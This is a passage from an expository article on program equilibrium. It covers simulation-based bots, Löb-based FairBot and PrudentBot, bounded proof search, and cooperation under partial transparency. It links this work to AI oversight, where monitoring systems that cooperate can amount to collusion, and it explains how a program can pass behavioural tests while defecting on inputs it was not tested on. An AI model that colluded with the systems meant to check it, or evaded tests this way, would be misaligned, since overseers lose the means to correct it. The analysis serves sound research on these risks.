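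In an evolving population, this fragility matters less at first, because offspring inherit their parent's text exactly, but it matters when a copy contains an error. A CliqueBot with one altered comment scores 0 against its parents and siblings, who score 2 with each other, so the altered program dies out. Selection therefore preserves every character of the program, including those that do nothing, and keeps cliques that arose separately from ever cooperating.

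The obvious remedy is to respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written, but this is surprisingly hard to define. Suppose a rule requires programs to treat opponents alike if they behave alike. The rule would not cover two CliqueBots that differ by one space, because they behave differently: each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other's. Cooper and colleagues restrict how a program may use the opponent's code. They call a program simulationist if it uses the submitted programs only by running them, and runs them only against each other or against programs that obey the same restriction. CliqueBot is not simulationist because it reads the opponent's code.

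### Running the opponent

The simplest simulationist program for the Prisoner's Dilemma simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. This works well against DefectBot and CooperateBot. It would also work if the players moved in turn, because the second player would see that it had to cooperate to get cooperation in return. But when two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither returns an action. If the rules count that as defection, both get 0.

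Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the program by letting it occasionally cooperate without looking:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability e:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose two copies play each other and e is 0.05. Each usually simulates the other, which usually starts another simulation, but at every level there is a 5% chance that the chain stops. When it stops, the innermost program returns C. The program that called it copies the C, and so does every program above it. Both players therefore cooperate every time, although each cooperates without simulating the other only 5% of the time.

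The chance of exactly n simulations is (1 − e)ⁿe, and the average is (1 − e)/e, or 19 when e is 0.05. At that value, about 0.6% of runs need 100 or more. Filan finds this wasteful because the programs simulate each other repeatedly without gaining new information. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognize the pattern and skip to the answer.

Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to tit for tat's first round, and simulating the opponent corresponds to observing its previous move. He shows that other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move can be turned into programs in the same way, and that these programs inherit the properties of the original strategies. For example, GroundedFairBot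 loses a little to DefectBot, just as tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in the first round.

### Why e can be as high as two thirds

Suppose one player submits GroundedFairBot and the other submits a program that defects against it with probability d. When GroundedFairBot simulates that program, it uses the same input that the program receives in the real match, so the simulated program also defects with probability d. GroundedFairBot defects only if it runs the simulation and the simulated program defects, so it cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − e)d.

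The other player receives 3 whenever GroundedFairBot cooperates and gives up 1 whenever her own program cooperates. Her expected payoff is

3[1 − (1 − e)d] − (1 − d) = 2 − (2 − 3e)d.

Any defection lowers her payoff if e is below 2/3, leaves it unchanged if e is exactly 2/3, and raises it if e is higher. Two GroundedFairBots therefore form an equilibrium when e is greater than 0 and at most 2/3, the bound Oesterheld reports. He adds that the two players can use different values of e, and one of them can even use 0, because one program that sometimes stops is enough to end the chain.

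### The cost of cooperating without looking

The bound of 2/3 determines when GroundedFairBot is stable once both players use it. GroundedFairBot does worse in a population of DefectBots, because it cooperates with a DefectBot with probability e and the DefectBot never cooperates. It earns −e on average, while the DefectBot earns 3e.

Let x be GroundedFairBot's share of the population, with DefectBot making up the rest and pairs forming at random. GroundedFairBot earns 2x − e(1 − x) and DefectBot earns 3ex. GroundedFairBot grows if

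2x − e(1 − x) > 3ex, that is, if x > e/(2 − 2e).

Below this share it shrinks, and above it, it goes on to take over. The table shows what different values of e cost:

| e | Average simulations against a copy | DefectBot's payoff against it | Share it needs to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.15 | 2.6% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.30 | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 50% |

The entry threshold in the last column is always 1 divided by twice the average number of simulations, so halving it requires twice as many simulations on average. For example, GroundedFairBot can grow from a 1% share only if it averages more than 50 simulations against a copy of itself. The threshold reaches 100% when e reaches 2/3, because DefectBot then earns 2 against GroundedFairBot, as much as GroundedFairBot earns against itself.

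CliqueBot has no such threshold, because it gives DefectBots nothing. In a population of 1,000, selection favors CliqueBots once there are two of them, but with e at 0.05 it favors GroundedFairBots only once there are about 27. Below that number, selection works against GroundedFairBots, and they can reach the threshold only by luck or if a group of them arrives at once. Adding a check for exact copies to GroundedFairBot would avoid the simulations between copies but would not change the threshold, because the losses come from matches with DefectBot.

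In return, GroundedFairBot cooperates with many more opponents, including reformatted versions of itself and versions that use a different e. Oesterheld uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to prove that GroundedFairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. Cooper and colleagues add that simulation works on programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. CliqueBot still defects against GroundedFairBot because their texts differ, so GroundedFairBot loses as much to CliqueBot as to DefectBot.

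GroundedFairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Oesterheld grants that nobody would want to cooperate with a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but he argues that an apparent CooperateBot submitted by another player may be part of a strategy. That player might choose at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only if the opponent cooperated with the one before it. A player who defects against CooperateBot would then lose the next program's cooperation. Filan responds that the world contains many more non-agents, such as his water bottle, than agents. Whether to cooperate with a CooperateBot depends on who, if anyone, submitted it. In a population where CooperateBots arise by random mutation, no player submitted them, and cooperating with them lets their share of the population drift upward.

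### What simulation can and cannot sustain

With three players, GroundedFairBot stops working if it simulates both opponents. Each simulation starts two more with probability 1 − e, so when e is below 1/2 the number of simulations tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance that the program ever halts is then at most e/(1 − e), which is about 5% when e is 0.05. The program could instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent. This is enough in some games, but not when the program should punish only the player who defected first, because an opponent who defects in the simulation may be punishing the third player.

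In their solution, each program determines how deep it is before it simulates anything. The program receives a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below e. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some of the initial numbers removed. The simulated programs then have lower counts, so the process eventually ends. The program also gets a full history of simulated rounds, which shows who defected first. If it stores results instead of recomputing them, the average running time is finite.

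When they all receive the same random sequence, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than her minimax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Without a shared sequence, they cannot achieve all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulationist programs can, as long as programs cannot retaliate by refusing to halt.

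Their counterexample has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer, but it takes two lawyers to enforce a fair split, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and ties this choice to a random number that stays the same throughout her opponents' simulations. Each opponent then independently detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time. Both hire lawyers 9/16 of the time, which gives pirate 1 9 pieces. The rest of the time she averages 13, so her average is 10.75. If they punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Either way, she does better than the 10 she would get by cooperating. Three programs that compare code could sustain full cooperation here, because any change to one program's text would alert both opponents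 at once.

The Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem. With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, simulation without shared randomness can sustain any payoffs that independent players could produce and that give every player more than their minimax payoff. The exact limits for other games remain unknown.

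Another of their examples, a trust game, shows that the number of simulations a program runs can also matter. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability g, and player 1 sends the money if a single simulation of that program is fair. Player 2 then expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars, which reaches $2.25 when g is 1/4, more than the $2 from always being fair. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, player 2 expects (1 − g)²(2 + 4g) dollars, which is never more than $2.

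### When simulation costs something

So far simulation has been free. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay for it. The fee matters in the trust game, where player 1 can pay c to see player 2's move before deciding whether to send money. If player 2 were always fair, player 1 would save the fee and send the money without checking, and player 2 would then do better by being greedy. The game therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium in which player 1 trusts player 2.

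If c is below 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which both players randomize. Player 1 checks two thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money unchecked. A greedy player 2 then gets 6 one third of the time, which averages 2, the same as being fair. Player 2 is fair with probability 1 − c/3, which makes checking and sending the money unchecked equally good for player 1. If checking costs 0.30, player 2 is fair 90% of the time, and players 1 and 2 average 3.60 and 2. Without simulation, player 1 would keep the money, for payoffs of 3 and 0. That outcome is still an equilibrium when simulation is available, because player 1 has no reason to pay to check if they expect player 2 to be greedy.

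If GroundedFairBot loses c from its payoff in every match, the share of the population it needs in order to grow among DefectBots rises to (e + c)/(2 − 2e). With e and c both at 0.05, that share is 5.3%, up from 2.6% when c is 0. Once GroundedFairBot has taken over, it earns 2 − c while a CooperateBot earns 2, so CooperateBots spread by selection instead of by drift. The more CooperateBots there are, the more a DefectBot can earn.

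## Programs that prove what the other will do

GroundedFairBot runs its opponent to find out what it does, while FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates. A short proof can establish what a very long computation would return, so two FairBots can reach an answer where two programs that only simulate each other would loop forever. They succeed because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

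### Provability and Löb's theorem

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. FairBot uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Any program can be encoded as a number, so "program X returns C when given program Y" becomes a statement about numbers that PA may be able to prove. Proofs can also be encoded as numbers, so PA can express statements about what PA itself proves. The notation □S means "PA proves S", and A → B means "if A, then B".

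The axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, so everything PA proves is true. FairBot therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it. One might expect PA to prove this about itself, so that □S → S would be a theorem for every S. Löb's theorem rules that out:

if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

Critch illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove the harmless-looking sentence "If PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself.

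The argument uses a sentence L that means "if PA proves L, then S". Logicians construct such sentences with the same trick that lets CliqueBot contain its own text. Suppose PA proves □S → S. Then PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves L.
2. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then S", because that is what L means.
3. PA also proves that it proves L, because it can check the proof.
4. Combining lines 2 and 3, PA proves S.
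5. Since □S → S, S is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if PA proves L, then S. That is L itself, so PA has now proved L.
7. Line 1 therefore holds without being supposed, and S follows.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves S, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes S true. PA can prove this implication, written □S → S, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

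Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or defended the right one with an invalid argument. Most thought that each program would wait for the other to commit first, so both searches would fail. But FairBot needs only a finite proof, which it can find without following its opponent's search to the end. The seven lines above show how to construct one.

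Mutual defection between two FairBots also looks consistent, since both would defect if no proof of cooperation existed. They cooperate because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", acts on proofs of defection instead. If PA proves that CupodBot defects against its copy, then it does defect, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that it defects. Two CupodBots therefore get 0 each, although they cooperate by default.

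Two FairBots by different programmers need a slightly longer argument. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Each program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other does, so A is equivalent to □B, and B to □A. PA can then derive:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' code.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
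4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The two programs' source code doesn't have to match, so a FairBot that is reformatted or written in another programming language still gets 2. The programs don't even need the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot whose axioms include PA's consistency cooperates with one whose axioms include PA's inconsistency.

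### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw, because many things that nobody would want to reward behave like CooperateBot. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it is in effect a CooperateBot. She would "cooperate" in return by going out and infecting her friends.

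Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a second test:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return C
    return D
```

PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA has no such proof requires knowing that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

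A computer can work out what such programs do to each other without searching for proofs. Barasz and colleagues use a method called Kripke semantics, and two of them wrote software that checks the results. For these programs, the method means filling in a table from left to right, with a row for each program and a column for each stage. At each stage, a statement counts as proved in PA if it held at every earlier stage, and as proved in PA+1 if it held at every earlier stage other than stage 0. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so everything counts as proved there. Stage 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. Each program actually makes the move that its row settles on.

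| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot using PA for both tests, against FairBot | C | D | D | D |

The last row shows how PrudentBot fails if its second test uses PA instead of PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and the altered PrudentBot defects against FairBot. It also defects against its own copy for the same reason. The original PrudentBot ignores stage 0 in its second test and cooperates with both FairBot and itself.

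With the standard payoffs, the program in each row earns:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No program earns more than PrudentBot in any column, but in every column at least one other program earns as much. FairBot does as well as PrudentBot against FairBots and PrudentBots, so PrudentBot gains an advantage over FairBot only when CooperateBots are present.

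PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. Suppose a program looks only for proofs about how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will find that proof and cooperate, and PA can prove this too. The program can then prove that FairBot cooperates with it, just as it can for CooperateBot, so it must treat the two alike. Barasz and colleagues conclude that no such program can both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

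### No program does best against everyone

No program earns the most against every possible opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 0 from that opponent, while DefectBot gets 3 (or, if X is DefectBot itself, CooperateBot gets 2).

That opponent recognizes X by its text, as CliqueBot recognizes itself. Admitting only what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents might avoid the problem. These programs act solely on what they can prove about the opponent's behavior toward them and toward simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not. Modal agents respond the same way to any two opponents that PA can prove behave identically, so an opponent's formatting doesn't affect their response.

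Even among modal agents, none is best. TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot scores 2 against it and PrudentBot scores 0. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. Limited foresight causes a separate problem. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of ever slower variants of FairBot, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot establishes cooperation with only finitely many of them.

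They doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, and they consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet. They have not formalized this claim. Because it depends on which programs are around, it cannot show that PrudentBot is the best program in general.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described so far cannot run on a computer. If PA has no proof that the opponent cooperates, the search never ends, and no general method can tell in advance whether a proof exists. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", solves this by checking only proofs of up to k characters.

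The limit leaves a gap in the argument for cooperation, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof but not a short one. Critch closed the gap. Write □ₖS for "PA proves S in at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In its simplest form, his theorem is that if PA proves

□ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k,

then PA also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. To apply it, let p(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy".

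DupocBot still has to find a proof of p(k) within its limit of k characters. PA proves the general result in some fixed number of characters, N. Applying it to a particular k takes at most about N more characters, plus the binary digits of k, and even a million has only 20 of those. When k is large enough, the total is below k and both copies find the proof.

Critch also proved a version for two different programs with different search limits. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and must search further when its opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough. The theorem does not give a usable figure for how high, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues consider the searches impractical to run, so they prove what the programs would do instead.

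Critch regards DupocBot as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two DupocBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. When one finds its proof, the other has not yet printed its move, so that printout cannot influence the first program. A causal reasoner might conclude that the other program should print D and collect 3, even though no program can get 3 from DupocBot, which cooperates only with programs it has proved will cooperate. This challenges only causal reasoners who choose acts, since those who choose a program to submit can still have a causal reason to submit DupocBot.

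### Surprises, and an argument from symmetry

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) present more programs that cooperate when one would expect defection, or the reverse. They list ten open problems and argue that game theory is poorly equipped for this setting, since even the outcome of a single game can be hard to work out.

One of their programs, CIMCIC (short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", a weaker statement than the one DupocBot needs. It is just as safe, because if CIMCIC cooperates, the proof guarantees that its opponent does too. Against an exact copy, the statement reduces to "if CIMCIC cooperates, CIMCIC cooperates", which can be proved without Löb's theorem, so the two cooperate.

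DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues gave an example in which it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong and that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is automatically true, because the "if" part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore supply the proof it is looking for, and it would defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for every opponent.

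One of the ten problems was to determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that DupocBot defects. The outcome can't be read directly from either program's code, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by using the symmetry between the two programs.

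The proof system consists of Peano arithmetic (PA), the symbols C and D for the two actions, and an axiom that one of these symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A search for a proof of a statement therefore succeeds if and only if a search with the same length limit succeeds for the statement with C and D exchanged.

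Swapping C and D in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and vice versa. Suppose that DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b when they meet. Swapping C and D in both programs gives the same match with the roles reversed, so CupodBot plays the opposite of a against DupocBot. That move is b by definition, so b is the opposite of a, and exactly one of the two cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so CupodBot must be the one that cooperates. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot gets −1, whatever limit they share.

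Hand-written arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues checked theirs in Lean, software that rejects any mathematical proof with an invalid step. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Because Lean checks their proofs, a mistake by an agent cannot produce a false theorem. A skeptic still has to check that ten basic definitions capture the intended programs and proof system, and to trust an existing library of formal logic.

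### When a search fails

The Lean work covers 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of them. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that another search fails.

DupocBot has this problem against CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove within k symbols that its opponent is exactly CupodBot. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot's search for a proof fails and it cooperates. To establish that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that this k-symbol search fails, and its own proof is also limited to k symbols.

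Such a proof cannot always fit within the length limit. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and PA would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of that failure fitted within k symbols, it would lead to a proof within the same limit that the program defects, and the search would have found that proof.

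This example shows that proving that a search failed sometimes takes more work than the search did, but not how much more. For the nine open pairs, the answer is tied to an unsolved problem in logic. For any number n, the proof system can prove that none of its proofs of length n or less reaches a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this takes at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. No one knows whether about n symbols are enough, but they would be if DupocBot could find the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot.

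The same problem affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues could give it a stronger proof system for its second test, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proofs have a length limit, the only way to strengthen the system is to raise that limit. The version they examined uses the same limit, k, for both tests. The table gives the row program's move first. Where two outcomes appear, the first holds if the proofs of failure don't fit within k, and the second if they do.

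| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | PrudentBot with limit k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | D, D or C, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D or D, D |
| PrudentBot with limit k | D, C | D, D | D, D or C, C | D, C or D, D | D, D or C, C |

So nobody knows whether two of these PrudentBots get 2 each or 0 each. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to limited proofs "with the right parameters", and the obvious candidate is a longer limit for the second test. With equal limits, DupocBot is the safer choice against a copy of itself, because their cooperation doesn't depend on the open problem. In their population simulations, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proofs don't fit within the limit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

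### Do provers and simulators cooperate?

Programmers working independently might write conditional cooperators in different ways. Oesterheld examined four such programs: FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot, which cooperates with probability e and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Setting proof length aside, he found that every pair cooperates, provided that PrudentBot's second test allows for a little randomness.

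The proof for FairBot and GroundedFairBot is short. Let S be "GroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If PA proves S, FairBot cooperates, by its code.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates without looking or copies FairBot's C.
3. So □S → S, and by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

The proof for CIMCIC is even easier, because line 2, with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, is the statement CIMCIC needs to prove. To handle GroundedFairBot's randomness in PA, we can treat the random digits as an extra input and consider the possible cases separately.

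PrudentBot needs the adjustment because GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent is certain to defect against DefectBot, so it defects against GroundedFairBot. When e is 0.05, its payoff is then 0.15 instead of 2. Oesterheld's version requires only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and it cooperates as long as θ is no more than 1 − e. With that change, and with e no higher than two thirds, any two of the four programs also form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them.

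GroundedFairBot works well with other programs because it simulates how the opponent plays against it, so its move follows directly from the opponent's. Simulators that test an opponent on third parties are less reliable partners. EBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with it. But DupocBot can prove that EBot will cooperate only by proving that its own search for a proof of cooperation fails against DefectBot. If that proof is too long for its search, DupocBot defects and EBot gets −1.

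Two simulators can also fail to reach mutual cooperation without using proofs. TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. EBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against EBot. TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, which meets EBot's condition for cooperating. EBot therefore cooperates and gets −1, while TitForTatBot gets 3.

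## Programs that see each other only in part

The programs in the last two sections received their opponent's exact code. In practice, a player might be able to test a program without reading it, or might know only who wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the code. They are interested in AI oversight, where cooperation between systems meant to check each other can amount to collusion.

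### Acting on a belief

A belief gives a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map, written τ, assigns a belief to every program. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, then p receives the belief τ(q) and plays run(p, τ(q)). If τ(q) always gives probability 1 to q, programs identify each other exactly. If τ(q) is the same for every q, the belief carries no information about the opponent's program, and the game reduces to the base game.

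Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold rule to adapt programs such as DupocBot to act on beliefs about which opponent they face. The program works out what it would do against each possible opponent if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents with which it would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call the program's caution.

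Take a population that contains only DupocBot and DefectBot, and suppose that the belief gives probability w to the actual opponent and 1 − w to the other program. DupocBot would cooperate with a copy of itself but not with DefectBot. Its total is therefore w when it meets a copy and 1 − w when it meets DefectBot, which leads to the following behavior:

| DupocBot's caution | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
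| 0.2 | cooperates with both | cooperates only with its copy |
| 0.8 | defects against both | cooperates only with its copy |

When w is 0.9, DupocBots spread among DefectBots at either level of caution. When w is 0.7, every program earns 0 if caution is 0.8, and DefectBots earn 3 from every DupocBot they meet if caution is 0.2. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector when it can read the code, but it loses this protection when it acts on a belief. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about programs the opponent might be, and the actual opponent may be a different one.

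### Changes that the opponent cannot detect

Some information about an opponent is useless for sustaining cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues identify when this happens. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program p that she might submit, every belief μ that p might receive and every action x, there is a program r such that

1. τ(r) = τ(p), so the opponent's program receives the same belief as before, and
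2. run(r, μ) = x.

A player with undetectable deviations can change what her program does without changing what the opponent's program learns. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player randomizes over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. For the proof, suppose that p and q form a program equilibrium in which p plays a and q plays b.

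1. Player 1's program receives the belief τ(q). Let x be her best reply to b in the base game.
2. By assumption, some program r plays x on that belief and gives q the same belief as p does.
3. If player 1 submits r instead of p, q receives the same input and still plays b. Player 1 then earns what x earns against b.
4. Since p and q are in equilibrium, this cannot be more than she earned before. So a is also a best reply to b.
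5. The same argument applies to player 2, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the base game survives under any transparency map, just as it does when programs can read each other's code.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player cooperates in a pure equilibrium if even one of them can deviate undetectably. The first four steps show that this player must defect. The opponent then does better by submitting DefectBot and earning 0 than by cooperating and earning −1.

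A player can have undetectable deviations only if many programs look alike. Each belief must be shared by at least one program for every action, so with eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four different beliefs.

Testing a program's behavior often leaves room for such deviations. If player 2 knows only how a program behaved on certain test inputs, player 1 can submit a different program that gives the same answers on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter this only if the inputs in the real match are indistinguishable from the test inputs.

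### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem leaves open how much transparency cooperation needs, so Duclaux and colleagues studied this by computer. They used eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot, TitForTatBot, EBot and two other simulators, DBot and OBot. DBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot and cooperates otherwise. OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

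Each belief gives a program at distance d from the actual opponent a probability proportional to e^(−d/T). A low T concentrates the belief on the actual opponent, while a high T spreads it almost evenly over all eight programs. For behavioral signals, distance is the number of opponents against which the two programs act differently. For syntactic signals, it is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger structure.

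To compare the two, they defined a transparency level. If all eight programs are equally likely, identifying one takes three bits. The transparency level is the share of those three bits that a single random draw from the belief provides on average. They varied the transparency level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and tried nine levels of caution. For each combination, they listed the equilibria and ran replicator dynamics from random starting populations.

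The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, for the six caution levels from 0.5 up:

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout. Below them, no population reached full cooperation, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. For example, with behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every population cooperates fully at 0.48.

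The change is sudden because programs act on a threshold. A program can switch from defection to cooperation when the total rises from 0.79 to 0.80. A caution of 1 requires full transparency because, at any lower level of transparency, each belief assigns some probability to every program, including those against which a conditional cooperator would defect.

With behavioral signals, populations never settled in three narrow bands below the threshold: at a transparency of 0.03 with a caution of 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 with a caution of 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 with a caution of 0.9. In these bands, CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot rose and fell in turn, and about 20% of matches ended in mutual cooperation over the long run. Syntactic signals produced no such cycles.

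These results assume that a proof that a search has failed is too long to fit within the programs' length limit. Whether this is true is the open question from the previous section, and the answer affects DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot. If such proofs do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in bands of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and then return, so more information about opponents would sometimes make full cooperation impossible.

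The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. With behavioral signals, the actual opponent has the highest probability whenever transparency is above 0, because no two of the eight programs behave identically. A program that simply picked the most probable opponent could therefore identify it at a transparency of 0.01. The programs in the experiment add up probabilities instead, so the numbers in the table apply to cautious programs of this kind and are not general limits on what programs can do with partial information.

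### Seeing only how similar the opponent is

Cooperation is possible with much less information than a probability for every program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives a single number that indicates how different the two programs are. In the simplest version, each player chooses a threshold θ, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than θ. That number is

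|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise, drawn separately for each program and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose both players choose a threshold of 0.75. The thresholds don't differ, so each program cooperates when its noise is at most 0.75. With the standard payoffs, each player earns 3 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 1.5 on average. If player 1 lowers her threshold to 0.5, the thresholds differ by 0.25. Her program now cooperates with probability 0.25 and her opponent's with probability 0.5, so her average payoff falls to 3 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25.

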